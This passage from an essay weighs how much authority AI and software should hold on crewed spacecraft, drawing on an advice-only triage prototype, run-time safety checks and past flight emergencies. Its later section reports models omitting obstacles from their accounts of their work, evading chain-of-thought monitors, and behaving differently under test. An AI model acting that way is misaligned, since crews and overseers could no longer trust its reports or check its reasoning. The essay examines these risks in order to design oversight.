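Pritchett's strongest objection is that a pilot can delegate authority to software and take it back, but "the human cannot delegate responsibility for the safe outcome". Under American aviation rules, the pilot in command remains responsible for the flight no matter how much of it software controls. The station's code of conduct puts the commander in a similar position, so a commander could have to answer for a decision that software made while the whole crew slept.

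It is reasonable to hold the commander responsible for choosing the setting, just as a manager is responsible for choosing whom to trust with a job, if the commander could see what the software was doing, predict what it would do next and stop it in time. When a fault does its harm within seconds, the commander can't take back authority in time, so responsibility belongs more fairly with the people who wrote the software and the flight rule that put it in charge.

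Shifting authority makes it harder to trace who was responsible for a decision. If the software wrongly shuts down a working coolant pump, investigators need to know whether the crew, a controller or the software itself chose the automated setting, and what information they had at the time. The spacecraft would have to record every change of setting, including who or what made it and why, as carefully as it records commands to the pump.

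## The case for AI that advises and does not act

Supporters of the fifth position would confine learned systems to advice, partly because it is easier to say who is responsible for a decision when only people make decisions. A language model could look for evidence, suggest causes and recommend a response, but a person would decide and conventional software would carry out the decision. They object to letting learned systems such as neural networks act, not to automation in general, so a rule that engineers wrote and tested could still stop a fan without anyone's approval.

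Space engineers have long worked in roughly this way, preferring control software that is deterministic (the same inputs always give the same output) and that they can verify before flight. *Emerging Autonomy Solutions for Human and Robotic Deep Space Exploration* (Luebbers, Chang and colleagues, 2021) calls this caution justifiable because a failed mission costs so much. Confining learned systems to advice would let crews use them without lowering the standard for software that operates the spacecraft.

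### What engineers can verify

Engineers can test some conventional programs on every possible input. If a rule for stopping a pump depends on ten yes-or-no conditions, a computer can check all 1,024 combinations in well under a second. Nobody can do this for a language model, because a 20-word question drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10⁸⁰ forms. Most would be nonsense, but testers will see only a tiny fraction of the sensible ones, and the model may answer two versions of the same question differently.

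The difference between neural networks and conventional software is one of degree, since NASA concedes that it cannot prove complex conventional software free of hazards either. But when a conventional program fails, engineers can usually find the faulty line and correct it. A neural network's behaviour depends on thousands to billions of numbers set during training, and engineers can rarely trace a mistake to any one of them.

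A mathematical proof can cover cases that nobody tests. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes how STARS, a US Air Force research programme, worked with Stanford University researchers on such a proof for a neural network that steers one simulated satellite to another in two dimensions. They proved that the network would eventually dock from any starting point within a set region and never arrive fast enough to crash. The STARS team considers this state of the art, but adds that such proofs work only for networks with few inputs and outputs, steering craft that move in fairly simple ways. A language model is far too large, and its task too open-ended, for this kind of proof.

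Without a proof, engineers have to rely on tests, and good results may not carry over to flight. In September 2026, OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Some models also show signs of recognising when they are in a test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI found more of these signs in GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, than in GPT-6 Astra. If a model behaves differently in a simulator than in flight, a thousand good simulator runs are weaker evidence than they would be for a conventional program.

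When an AI only advises, a person has a chance to catch an error before it does harm. Suppose one in 50 of an assistant's recommendations is wrong. In the 1993 simulated flying task, volunteers caught about a third of the program's failures. A crew that did no better would act on bad advice about once in 75 times, which is only a small improvement. A crew that caught nine bad recommendations in ten would act on bad advice once in 500 times. Crews should do better than the volunteers, who were busy with other tasks, if they have time and some evidence that did not come from the assistant.

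People can also weigh factors that nobody gave the software. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions* (Anderson, 2026) gives the example of a program that avoids a piece of debris by choosing a path that adds months to the voyage. A crew might well prefer another path, so Anderson would have the software present several options with their risks.

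Using AI as an adviser can also be a first stage toward letting it act. One engineer interviewed for *Perspectives on Level of Autonomy Decisions in Space Robotics* (Smith, Mott and Williams, 2024) planned to have people control a new robot's first mission and use the data to automate later ones. An AI assistant's recommendations could provide similar data, because engineers could compare each one with what turned out to be wrong with the spacecraft.

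### A system for investigating alarms

In October 2026, Lopez-Francos and colleagues described a prototype that shows how such an adviser might work. It does what they call triage, helping the crew decide what to do next while the cause of an alarm is still uncertain. Fault protection still detects the problem, and safing can still act at once.

Several programs share the work, and only some of them are learned systems.

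| Part | Kind of software | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Learned (a language model) | Talks with the crew, proposes the next question or inspection and passes requests to the other parts |
| State record | Conventional | Keeps the official account of the alarm, the evidence and the possible causes |
| Diagnostic service | Conventional | Ranks the possible causes |
| Authority layer | Conventional | Checks each request against permissions and safety limits |
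| Image reader | Learned (a model that handles pictures and text) | Describes what the robot's pictures show |
| Command tool | Conventional | Carries out a procedure that the crew have approved |

The crew would think of the coordinator as the AI, but it has very little authority. It cannot change the official record, rate how likely a cause is, approve its own requests, steer the robot or send commands to critical equipment.

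The state record is separate from the conversation because a conversation is an unreliable way to store facts about a spacecraft. If an astronaut said "I think the vent is shut", a language model might later repeat this as a certainty. The record keeps the astronaut's original words beside a structured version. It stores the source, time, place and quality of each piece of evidence, and nobody can alter its log of decisions afterwards. It also distinguishes between a measurement that nobody took, one that failed and one that found nothing. In the ammonia alarm of January 2015, for example, an unplugged air monitor was not evidence that the air was clean.

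The replay of that alarm has six steps:

1. Fault protection detects a possible leak and stops the ventilation without waiting for approval. The coordinator tells the crew to move to the safe area and confirm that everyone is there.
2. The coordinator asks whether anyone noticed irritation, haze, droplets or unusual noises before leaving. Nobody did.
3. The diagnostic service ranks three explanations: a real leak, a false reading and some other cooling fault. The crew's answers make a leak less likely, but the module stays sealed because a leak would be so dangerous.
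4. The diagnostic service picks out an air measurement near the heat exchanger as the most useful next piece of evidence. The authority layer rejects sending a person to take it but allows a robot to go.
5. A small flying robot, already inside the sealed module, takes pictures, checks temperatures and samples the air. It finds no ammonia. Separate diagnostics show that a data unit is in an inconsistent state, so a false reading becomes the leading explanation.
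6. The coordinator explains what changed the ranking and offers an approved procedure for restarting the data unit. An astronaut approves it, the command tool carries it out, and the alarm reading clears.

The coordinator still does not declare the module safe. One clean sample beside the heat exchanger shows little about the air elsewhere, so the crew need a separate measurement of the cabin air before they return. The crew can change, refuse or postpone any recommendation, and mission control can review the log when the signal reaches Earth.

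The robot receives a task instead of a stream of steering commands. The task specifies the target, the measurements to take, the sensors the robot may use, the conditions for stopping and a time limit. A mistake by the coordinator might therefore send the robot to inspect the wrong rack, but could not make it turn a valve on the way.

### Gathering information and changing the spacecraft

The design depends on separating epistemic actions from operational ones. Epistemic actions gather information, such as asking the crew a question, looking up data or sending the robot to take a picture. The coordinator can propose these only from a fixed list, and the authority layer checks each one and gets the crew's confirmation where the rules require it. Operational actions change the spacecraft or commit the crew to a serious response. Conventional software carries these out, and they need the crew's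 approval unless they are part of safing that people approved in advance.

An AI coordinator that can read sensors and ask questions freely, but cannot issue commands on its own, has the most freedom where its mistakes do the least harm. A pointless question wastes a minute, but a wrong command could shut down the cooling. The crew also don't have to approve every sensor reading. If they did, they would soon start approving requests without reading them.

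Some actions belong to both kinds, however, because engineers often diagnose a machine by changing it. In 2015, restarting the data unit tested the theory that the reading was false and also fixed the problem. Lopez-Francos and colleagues treat the restart as operational, which is the cautious choice. Even a robot inspection can change the spacecraft if someone has to open a hatch to let the robot through, though in their scenario the robot is already in the sealed module. Whoever writes the fixed list has to look for such side effects in advance.

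### One successful run

Lopez-Francos and colleagues built the system on a desktop computer and ran all the models locally so that the crew would not need a link to Earth. A small robot called Reachy Mini spoke to the crew. A second robot, MARS, stood in for the flying robot. It found its own way to a mock equipment rack and took real pictures, but the test did not cover flight inside a cabin. The spacecraft data was synthetic, the ammonia reading was simulated, and the command tool reset a mock-up component.

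The sequence worked from alarm to reset, and the log recorded each request, check and approval. This showed that the parts worked together, but the researchers acknowledge it did not show that a crew would diagnose a fault more accurately or more quickly with the system than without it.

The scenario was also easier than the original alarm. Its designers knew the answer, and their list of three explanations included a false reading from the start, whereas engineers in 2015 had more or less ruled one out. If the true cause is missing from the diagnostic service's list, ranking the other causes more carefully will not find it, although a language model might suggest that something is missing. Tests with missing, late and contradictory evidence are still to come. The researchers suggest using NASA's simulated Mars habitat to measure accuracy, workload, trust and decision quality.

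### What astronauts prefer

Anderson used a 34-question online survey to ask future users what they wanted. It was open in June and July 2025 to people in NASA's astronaut office and its analogue astronaut office. Analogue astronauts live through simulated missions on Earth. Of the 123 people who received it, 27 started the survey and 25 finished. Seventeen of the 27 were analogue astronauts, and eight had flown in space.

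The survey presented four situations: running life support, doing routine checks, repairing a carbon dioxide scrubber while a backup worked, and responding to a hole in the hull. For each one, respondents chose how much the AI should do. The most popular role was "assistant", though the answers varied with the situation. When asked about decisions in general, 16 people favoured collaboration and 14 favoured human decisions with AI as a tool, and some evidently chose both. Nobody wanted fully autonomous AI.

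Nearly all respondents wanted people to be able to override the AI at all times. Up to 84 percent wanted its decisions to be fully explainable, and in one situation 92 percent wanted it to be at least 99 percent free of errors. Most respondents trusted AI somewhat in dangerous settings, but few trusted it fully. Respondents would accept a higher risk of failure in scientific experiments than in life support, navigation or emergencies.

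These results support human supervision more clearly than they support advice alone. Anderson defined an assistant as a system that "executes commands under supervision", so a respondent who chose "assistant" may have been happy for the AI to operate a valve while an astronaut watched.

The sample was also small. Anderson puts the margin of error at 17.6 percentage points, so a result of 60 percent could reflect a true figure from about 42 to 78 percent. The rejection of full autonomy was unanimous, but even if the 27 had been a random sample, up to about 11 of the 123 might still have favoured it. The margin of error also doesn't account for the possibility that, because the 27 were volunteers, people with strong views about AI were more likely to respond.

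In written comments, some respondents set conditions for trusting AI. One wanted engineers to freeze the flight version so that crews and ground teams would work with the same system. Another would accept an AI that could not explain every decision if it had outperformed people. A third would judge the risk by whether the AI could do damage faster than a person could prevent it, a test similar to time to effect.

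A preference for human control does not show that human control is safer. Some of the five space-robotics professionals whom Smith and colleagues interviewed worried that people would make worse decisions than the software, and one feared an operator "burning all of the propellant". To increase trust in the system, one company let people abort an operation, although an abort at the wrong moment could have raised the risk. The interviewee who feared wasted propellant had also given astronauts work that the system did not need them to do, so that they would feel involved. Feeling involved may be good for a crew on a long voyage, but that is a reason for human control separate from safety.

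### When nobody can approve in time

The most obvious objection to advice-only AI is that a crew may not have time to approve an action. Anderson, who favours AI as a collaborator under human supervision, also describes an AI system that detects when debris has damaged one of four navigation sensors, immediately stops using that sensor's readings and then alerts the ground. If the system had to wait for an astronaut's approval, the spacecraft would be navigating with bad data in the meantime.

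Conventional software could handle that case, since a written rule can discard a sensor that disagrees with the other three. Lopez-Francos and colleagues let safing act without approval for the same reason. The objection therefore applies only to faults that are too fast for people and too complicated for written rules. For example, a lander might lose several thrusters at once in a combination its designers never considered. A neural network trained on thousands of simulated failures might keep the lander upright when conventional software could not. But the network might also fail, because learned controllers can become unreliable when a craft moves in ways their training did not cover.

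A base on Mars may stand empty between crews, leaving nobody there to approve an action, and approval from Earth can take 44 minutes, or much longer if the radio link is down. While a spacecraft or base is empty, Lopez-Francos and colleagues would let software take only actions that people have approved in advance, that someone can reverse, and that stay within verified limits. In their example, software at a lunar base could isolate a faulty power connector and wait, because somebody can reconnect it later.

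This rule works less well when the only useful action is permanent. Suppose a fuel tank on Mars starts to leak, and a small explosive charge closes the only valve that can seal it, which then cannot reopen. If the leak would empty the tank in 20 minutes, nobody on Earth could approve closing the valve in time. Mission planners could write a flight rule for that leak, but they could not write one for every combination of faults.

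Luebbers and colleagues argue that requiring deterministic software makes some missions impossible. They describe a battery-powered robot exploring Jupiter's moon Europa. Its surroundings would be too uncertain for engineers to plan every movement in advance, and contact with Earth too rare and costly for people to guide it closely. But nobody's life depends on such a robot, so a mission like this is a better place than a crewed spacecraft to test how much a learned system can do unsupervised.

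### Checking a learned controller's commands

The STARS team, working on satellites, offers a way to let a neural network act without first proving it safe. A smaller conventional program, called a run-time check, examines every command the network issues. It passes safe commands unchanged and alters unsafe ones before they reach the thrusters. Engineers have to verify the check but not the network.

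As an illustration, suppose a neural network is flying a capsule towards a space station. Engineers set a speed limit of 0.1 metres per second at the docking port, plus 0.01 for every metre of distance. At 90 metres the limit is 1 metre per second. Let *h* be the safety margin, the speed limit minus the capsule's actual speed. The capsule is within the limit as long as *h* is zero or more. A check that waited for *h* to become negative would act too late, so it limits how fast the margin can shrink:

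d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*,

where α is a positive number that the engineers choose. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may shrink, and at zero it may not shrink at all.

If α is 0.1 per second and the capsule is moving at 1 metre per second, then at 100 metres the speed limit is 1.1 metres per second, and the margin is 0.1 and may shrink by 0.01 each second. Coasting shrinks it by that amount, because the capsule gets a metre closer each second and the limit falls by 0.01. The network may therefore coast or brake, but not speed up. If the capsule coasts to 90 metres, the margin is zero and it must slow by at least 0.01 metres per second every second. The check passes a command to brake twice that hard unchanged, but replaces a command to coast with the gentlest braking that keeps the capsule within the limit.

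The check can enforce many limits at once by finding the smallest change to the command that satisfies all of them. The STARS team lists 11 such limits for satellites, including keeping a safe distance, staying on a path that would avoid a collision even if the satellite lost power, pointing sensitive instruments away from the Sun, and keeping enough charge in the battery. Some limits, such as total fuel use, do not fit this method. For those, the check can predict where the network's command would lead and, if the result is unsafe, switch to a simple backup controller that engineers have verified.

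Tests of the system were encouraging, but none involved a crew. In a laboratory, the team flew drones that moved like satellites, and the learned controller did its task while staying within its limits. On two kinds of processor, one of them built to tolerate radiation, the network and most versions of the check each took less than 2 milliseconds per command, fast enough for ten commands a second.

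The same check can limit what a person commands. In a test at the Georgia Institute of Technology, someone steered a platform with a joystick while the check kept the platform's sensor from pointing into a forbidden area. On a crewed spacecraft, such a check might prevent some of the mistaken overrides that worry supporters of automatic flight. But if it had bad data, it could block a pilot's correct command, so the crew would need a way to bypass it.

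When the team trained a network with the check running, the network unexpectedly learned to enter risky situations and rely on the check to correct it, much as pilots can come to depend on safety equipment. Penalising the network whenever the check stepped in prevented this.

Run-time checks have other weaknesses that matter more on a crewed spacecraft. They rely on sensors, so a false reading can make a dangerous command look safe. They also need a safe state to which they can move the spacecraft. A satellite can enter a path around its neighbour that uses no fuel and avoids a collision, but a lander 500 metres above the ground can't stop and wait. When two safety limits conflict, someone must already have decided which matters more. In the STARS design, a human operator ranks the limits, can switch some of them off, and can send commands that override the network. The team had not yet tested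 how well operators would do this.

Engineers can write a formula for a safe speed or temperature, but not for a correct diagnosis. A run-time check could stop a learned system from overheating a module, but it would let the system shut down the wrong pump if every reading stayed within limits. The STARS approach therefore weakens the case for advice-only AI in steering and pointing, where engineers can define safety precisely. It weakens that case much less for diagnosing unfamiliar faults, the task the triage prototype is built for.

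### Advice that leaves something out

An adviser that cannot control the spacecraft can still do harm if it leaves out something the crew need to know. Current models sometimes do this. In two tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller companion Sol failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026). The two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's other tests of whether its models behave as intended. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, substantially reduced the omissions.

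Neither test involved a spacecraft, so the results do not show how often an assistant would leave something out when advising a crew. The prototype also used much smaller models. But a similar omission on board could be dangerous. If a robot's ammonia sensor failed to start and the assistant reported only that the inspection had found no ammonia, the crew might take off their masks.

Asking the assistant to explain itself may not reveal the gap, because a model can write a plausible account of its work that leaves out the same obstacle. Some developers therefore use a second program to read the reasoning a model writes while it works, but Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some of OpenAI's tests. The respondents who wanted fully explainable decisions may be asking for something current language models cannot reliably provide.

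The triage prototype offers some protection. The state record logs the robot's report as a failed measurement whatever the coordinator tells the crew, and the coordinator cannot declare the problem solved without a valid measurement. But a crew sheltering in masks may listen to the coordinator and never open the record. Designers could show failed and missing measurements on the approval screen, directly from the record, so that an astronaut sees them before approving anything.

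## Failures in flight and who recovered from them

Supporters of all five positions cite real emergencies, and they often cite the same flight in support of different positions. The cases below involved conventional software, so they provide much better evidence about crew control, automatic flight and ground authority than about learned systems.

### Gemini 8

On 16 March 1966 Neil Armstrong and David Scott made the first docking in orbit, joining their Gemini 8 capsule to an Agena, an uncrewed rocket stage that NASA had launched as a target. About half an hour later the joined craft began to roll. Controllers had warned the crew that the Agena's attitude control might malfunction, so Scott switched it off. The rolling stopped, then started again.

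The crew still suspected the Agena and undocked from it, which made the spin worse. One of Gemini's own thrusters had stuck on, probably because of an electrical fault, and it was now pushing a much lighter craft. The capsule was soon turning about once a second, and the men's vision began to blur. Armstrong shut down the main thrusters and stopped the spin with a separate set meant for reentry. The flight rules required an early landing once that set had been used, and the crew came down in the Pacific less than 11 hours after launch.

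Mission control could do very little because the trouble began while the capsule was out of radio range, and the crew had already undocked by the time they made radio contact with a tracking ship. Gemini's computer did nothing because it had no program to detect a stuck thruster and shut it off.

Gemini 8 is a good reason to give the pilot a second, independent way to steer. It is weaker evidence that people are better than software, because designers can foresee a thruster that will not shut off, and modern fault protection would normally close its valves. The crew also misdiagnosed the fault at first, partly because the ground's warning had led them to suspect the Agena.

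### Apollo 11

Armstrong was also flying on 20 July 1969, when the computer in Apollo 11's lunar module showed alarms during the descent to the Moon. A radar that the crew did not need for landing was sending the computer useless signals, which took up more than a tenth of its processing time and left it unable to finish all its jobs.

The programmers of the Apollo 11 lunar module's guidance computer had prepared for an overload. Several times in a few minutes, the software restarted itself, dropped the less important jobs and went on steering. The crew saw only an alarm with a code number, first 1202 and later 1201. Neither astronaut recognised the codes, so they asked Houston what they meant.

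Houston could answer because controllers had made a mistake in a simulation shortly before the flight. They had called off a landing over a similar alarm when they could have continued. Jack Garman, a young engineer in a back room, then listed the alarms and what to do about each. When 1202 appeared, he told the guidance officer, Steve Bales, that the landing could go on as long as the alarm did not keep recurring. The crew had their answer less than half a minute after first reporting the alarm.

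The computer was also steering towards a crater surrounded by boulders, which it could not detect. Armstrong took over at a height of roughly 150 metres and flew on to smoother ground. He controlled the craft's tilt by hand and set its rate of descent with a switch, while the computer adjusted the engine to hold that rate. He landed with less than a minute of fuel left.

The computer's restarts mattered at least as much as Armstrong's piloting, which popular accounts emphasize, because his controls worked through the same computer. If it had stopped, he would probably have had to abort. The alarms also drew his attention inside the cabin when he would otherwise have been studying the ground ahead. A person looking out a window could avoid the boulders, which the software of 1969 could not do. A lander with laser sensors might manage it today.

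### The collision with Mir

On 25 June 1997 Vasily Tsibliyev, the commander of the Russian space station Mir, was trying to dock a Progress cargo ship by remote control. Nothing on the ship had broken, but Russian managers had the crew dock it by hand with the automatic system off to see whether crews could do without that system, which came from Ukraine and was becoming expensive.

That also took away the system's radar measurements of distance and speed. Tsibliyev had a television picture from a camera on the Progress, but the station was hard to pick out against the clouds below. His crewmates, Aleksandr Lazutkin and Michael Foale, looked for the ship through the windows to measure its distance with a hand-held device, but saw it too late. Tsibliyev had last trained for the manoeuvre on Earth, before his launch in February. He braked, but the Progress was coming in too fast. It hit a solar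 panel and then the hull of the Spektr module, and air began to leak out.

The crew then cut the cables running through Spektr's hatchway and sealed the module off before the pressure fell too far. The collision had also set the station turning, so its solar panels no longer faced the Sun and it lost most of its power. Foale estimated the rate of turn by watching the stars through a window, and the crew used their Soyuz capsule's engines to correct it.

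Mir therefore belongs on both a list of rescues and a list of accidents under manual control. Blaming the pilot is too simple, because the people who planned the test gave him a task he could not do reliably with the picture he had. NASA warns of this danger when it says that manual control is unsafe without adequate displays. People on the ground decided to fly without the radar, and they had plenty of time to think about it.

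### Starliner's approach to the station

The best-documented recent case is the first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner, which launched on 5 June 2024 with NASA astronauts Butch Wilmore as commander and Suni Williams as pilot. NASA's mission control in Houston ran the flight under contract to Boeing, and Ed Van Cise was the flight director during the approach to the International Space Station.

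Starliner steers with 28 small thrusters in four housings around its service module, the section behind the cabin. Eight face backwards and push the craft forwards. Fault protection software monitors the pressure inside each thruster and stops using any that is too weak. In an interview for the USS Constitution Museum's *Episode 1*, Williams put the limit at about half the normal thrust. According to New Space Economy, the software does this because unburned propellant could build up in a weak thruster and explode.

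On 6 June, as Starliner closed in on the station, the software began to shut thrusters off. Wilmore described what followed to Berger, in *Starliner’s flight to the space station was far wilder*, an Ars Technica interview from April 2025. In his account, the count went like this:

| Event | Thrusters off | Further failures the craft could survive with full control |
|---|---|---|
| Second thruster fails, about 260 metres from the station | 2 | 1 |
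| Third fails, with Wilmore flying by hand | 3 | 0 |
| Fourth fails | 4 | Full control already lost |
| First attempt at recovery brings back two | 2 | 1 |
| Fifth fails | 3 | 0 |
| Second attempt brings back two more | 1 | 1 or more |

After the fourth failure, Starliner could not move forwards and had poor control of pitch (nose up and down) and yaw (nose side to side). It could not have docked in that state, according to passages from NASA's investigation report quoted in The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026).

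Williams says mission control had told Wilmore to take over manually at about 265 metres. This was mainly to prevent an automatic abort. In automatic mode, the loss of thrusters would have caused the software to cancel the docking and fly Starliner away from the station. With Wilmore flying, the craft could hold its position while the crew and mission control decided what to do.

The flight rules also called for leaving, because Starliner no longer had enough working thrusters to survive two more failures. Wilmore expected an order to back away and did not know that flight directors in Houston were already discussing whether to waive the rule. They waived it. Both astronauts had privately reached the same conclusion as the flight directors, because they needed the same thrusters to point the craft for its return to Earth, and Wilmore thought they probably could not get home. If the radio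 had failed, they would have flown towards the station to see how well they could control the craft.

The investigators later agreed with the waiver, concluding that backing off for another try or going straight home could have made the thruster trouble worse and put the crew at greater risk. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, wrote in a letter to staff in February 2026 that "flight rules were appropriately challenged" (NASASpaceflight, 2026). In this case, the decision made under pressure was better than the one made in advance. The rule protected the station from an unsteady spacecraft and was sensible for a craft that could safely leave, but its writers had apparently not planned for one that might not be able to.

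### Who brought the thrusters back

Mission control ordered the recovery. Controllers could see the pressure in each thruster, which the cockpit displays did not show, and decided to fire the failed ones one at a time from the ground. Van Cise's team would name a thruster and count down, and Williams would relay the call to Wilmore, who could not press the talk button because both his hands were on the controls. Wilmore then had to let go of the controls, and the craft drifted for a few moments with nobody steering.

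Wilmore told Berger that letting go of the controls "was not easy to do". He had spent years helping to develop manual approaches and thought he was the best person to fly this one. But he could choose when to do it. Williams says that if he had not been ready, he would have said no, she would have told Houston, and everyone would have waited.

After each firing, controllers asked the astronauts whether they had heard the thruster. They had, which showed that the valves were opening. In training, thrusters had either worked or been dead, but these thrusters were weak, and the software treated weak thrusters as failed. During the approach, controllers also changed the software's settings so that it would keep using thrusters that fell below its minimum thrust.

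Wilmore then had to fly Starliner to within about 200 metres of the station before the software could take over again. Neither astronaut was keen to give up control. Wilmore worried that he might not get manual control back, and he had told flight directors in earlier simulations that he might refuse to hand over. Williams wondered whether the automation was causing the trouble. Controllers, who had the pressure readings, told them the thrusters were at fault. Wilmore handed over control, and the software docked the craft on its second opportunity, a little over an hour late.

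Wilmore flew the spacecraft, mission control ordered the recovery, and the software shut off thrusters and later carried out the docking. Authority passed between them several times in about an hour, which best supports the case for adjustable autonomy. The handovers worked because the information they depended on moved quickly: a count of three from Houston and a yes or no from the cockpit. Supporters of ground authority can fairly point out that mission control diagnosed the problem and fixed it.

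The case for automatic flight is weaker here, but it still has some merit. The software correctly detected that the thrusters were weak, but apparently nothing stopped it from shutting off so many that the craft lost control. A better program might have weighed the danger of using a weak thruster against the danger of being unable to steer. Controllers might also have been able to cancel the automatic abort and let the software hold the craft in place. Nobody tried that, so the flight shows that having a pilot worked, but not that a pilot was necessary.

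### Whether manual flying caused the failures

In the summer of 2024, NASA seemed to think that flying by hand had made the trouble worse. Steve Stich, the manager of its commercial crew programme, said some manual manoeuvring had "put some extra stress on the thrusters" and that NASA would drop such manoeuvres from the return, according to SpaceNews.

The investigators took a different view in the report that NASA released on 19 February 2026, writing that manual piloting "did not specifically contribute" to the shutdowns. SpaceQ (2026) reprints this finding and the probable causes. The oxidiser, the chemical that the fuel burns with, had partly vaporised before it reached the thrusters, and Teflon seals in the valves had bulged and restricted the flow. The number of firings that the control software demanded was also a probable cause.

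These statements can both be true. Every firing heats a thruster, whether or not a pilot commands it. The crew had flown by hand for about two hours on the first day, which may have added some heat and wear. But the first two thrusters failed on the second day before Wilmore took over, and Starliner had also lost thrusters on both of its earlier, uncrewed test flights. It would therefore be wrong to cite Starliner as a case of a pilot wearing out the spacecraft he was trying to save.

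Engineers had missed the problem on those earlier flights partly because they lacked data. Some firings lasted only five milliseconds, and the craft recorded thruster pressure much less often than the thrusters fired, according to New Space Economy. If it had taken ten readings a second, it would have caught a firing that short about one time in 20. Engineers also blamed the earlier shutdowns on faulty sensors, when the readings reflected failing hardware. In the 2015 ammonia alarm, by contrast, experts had trusted data that a fault had corrupted.

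### The return without a crew

Starliner stayed at the station for three months while engineers tested thrusters on the ground and in orbit. In August 2024 NASA decided to bring it back without its crew. Stich said the main reason for the decision was "needing a higher level of certainty" before putting the crew on board, NASA reported.

The craft flew home by itself on 6 September, with controllers able to send commands if necessary, as NASA (2024) had announced. Boeing updated seven sets of mission data but otherwise left the software unchanged, according to NASASpaceflight's *Starliner Calypso has undocked and returned to Earth without CFT crew* (2024). This time, controllers overruled the fault protection in advance, so that the software would not turn off overheated thrusters during the deorbit burn. After the landing, Stich did not know whether any thrusters had become hot enough for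 this to matter, SpaceNews reported.

Starliner landed accurately in New Mexico, but it had another failure on the way. One of the 12 thrusters on the crew cabin, which are separate from those on the service module, did not fire, and its backup took over. Nobody was aboard, but the investigators wrote that losing the backup too "would have resulted in a loss of crew". A pilot could not have helped, because no thruster would have been left to turn the craft in the direction those two controlled.

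A safe landing does not prove that NASA was wrong to keep the astronauts off the craft. Even a one-in-20 chance of losing it would have been far too dangerous for a crew with another way home.

The weeks of debate on the ground went worse than the hour-long approach. During the approach, everyone knew who was in charge. Williams says it was the flight director while the radio worked, and Wilmore if it failed. Afterwards, NASA's commercial crew and space station programmes and Boeing had overlapping roles, and the investigators found that it was unclear who had the authority to decide. People they interviewed described shouting in meetings. Some engineers felt they had to prove the craft unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. The astronauts, listening from orbit, also had doubts, because the ground tests used a single thruster rather than a full housing where neighbouring thrusters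 would heat it.

This case complicates the argument that people on the ground should handle slow problems. More time and more experts led to a defensible decision, but the extra time also let commercial and personal pressures into the discussion. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's safety advisory panel, said that declaring a mishap soon after docking would have made the lines of authority much clearer. NASA did not declare one until February 2026. Starliner's next flight, planned for January 2027 at the earliest, will carry cargo but no crew.

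### Flying Orion by hand

NASA used Artemis II, which launched on 1 April 2026 and took four astronauts around the Moon, to test manual control of its Orion capsule when nothing was wrong with the steering. The main test began about three hours after launch and lasted about 70 minutes. NASA planned for Orion to turn itself around and stop about 90 metres from the rocket's used upper stage. The crew would then use hand controllers to bring it slowly to within about nine metres, guided by a camera and a target 60 centimetres wide. They would make very small movements at that distance to see how precisely the craft responded, then back off and repeat the approach from the side.

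After the crew completed the test, the software flew Orion away from the stage, according to NASA's *Artemis II Flight Update*. NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 4* reports that Christina Koch and Jeremy Hansen took turns at the controls for 41 minutes on 4 April. They tried one thruster mode that allowed all six kinds of movement and another that allowed three. Neither update includes the pilots' ratings of Orion's handling.

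Reid Wiseman and Victor Glover were to repeat the second manual flying test on 8 April, but NASA cancelled it. Pressure had been rising in part of Orion's propulsion system, and engineers on the ground planned to investigate by testing the system that evening. Starlust's *Artemis II mission update* explains that manual flying would have turned the craft and disturbed the results.

These tests measured handling. They can help NASA judge whether Orion meets its manual-control rule, and they let engineers check their simulators. But no thruster failed while the crew were flying, no sensor gave a false reading, and nobody had to decide whether to take over from the software.

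On Starliner's first day in orbit, Wilmore flew manual tests so precise that he was tempted to give the craft a 1, the best score on the Cooper-Harper scale and one he had never awarded. A day later, with three thrusters out, he found the control "sluggish" and thought it was "not the same spacecraft". His public accounts differ in tone. In Boeing's *CFT Commander Rates Starliner Handling of Manual Flying Tests* (2024), written while he was still at the station, he praised the handling even with thrusters down. Both the first day's scores and that article would have given a poor idea of how Starliner flew after the thrusters failed.

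### Why these flights cannot settle the dispute

Failures in flight are too few to show reliably how often crews recover from them. Suppose crews had faced four emergencies and recovered from all four. By the 95 percent standard used earlier for landing tests, this would show only that they recover more than about 47 percent of the time, and only if the four emergencies were a random sample.

On Starliner's uncrewed flight of May 2022, three rear-facing thrusters failed and the craft docked with the station without anyone taking over. The flight is less well remembered than Gemini 8 and Apollo 11, which people remember because they were dramatic and involved a famous pilot, but it is one of the closest comparisons for Starliner's crewed flight two years later. It suggests that the software could cope with losing those three thrusters in that day's conditions, but doesn't show how it would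 have handled a fourth failure.

Automatic recoveries are easy to miss because they get little publicity when they work. For example, when a program switches to a spare pump, a controller might only note it in a log. Crews also prevent accidents without drawing attention, by noticing a wrong switch setting before it does harm or by deciding not to intervene.

Counting every fault would remove that bias but create another problem. If the software resolves 95 of 100 faults and the crew save the spacecraft from three of the remaining five, the software's success rate is 95 percent and the crew's is 60 percent. That comparison understates the crew's contribution, because they faced only the faults that had defeated the software. Without the crew, the spacecraft would have been lost five times instead of twice. A collection of famous rescues misleads in the other direction, because it would include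 the crew's three successes and none of the software's 95.

Records of failures depend on how officials classify them. NASA's most serious category, a Type A mishap, covers an unexpected loss of controlled flight, or damage costing more than $2 million. The Starliner flight exceeded the cost threshold about a hundredfold, according to Isaacman's letter, but NASA took 20 months to classify it as a Type A mishap. The investigators recommended the change partly so that the flight would enter the agency's mishap database, where later engineers would find it. A 2025 search of the database for losses of control on crewed spacecraft would presumably have missed the most important recent case.

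We know what Armstrong did about the boulders when he landed, and that a flight without the radar wrecked Spektr, but we also don't know how either flight would have gone with a different person or system in control.

### A comparison that would help

A useful first step would be a log of every significant fault on every crewed flight, including those that software handled alone. For each fault, it would record the time to effect, who or what detected it, decided on a response and acted, and how it ended. It should also include uncrewed flights of the same vehicle. The log would show which faults each party deals with, but not how well another party would have handled them.

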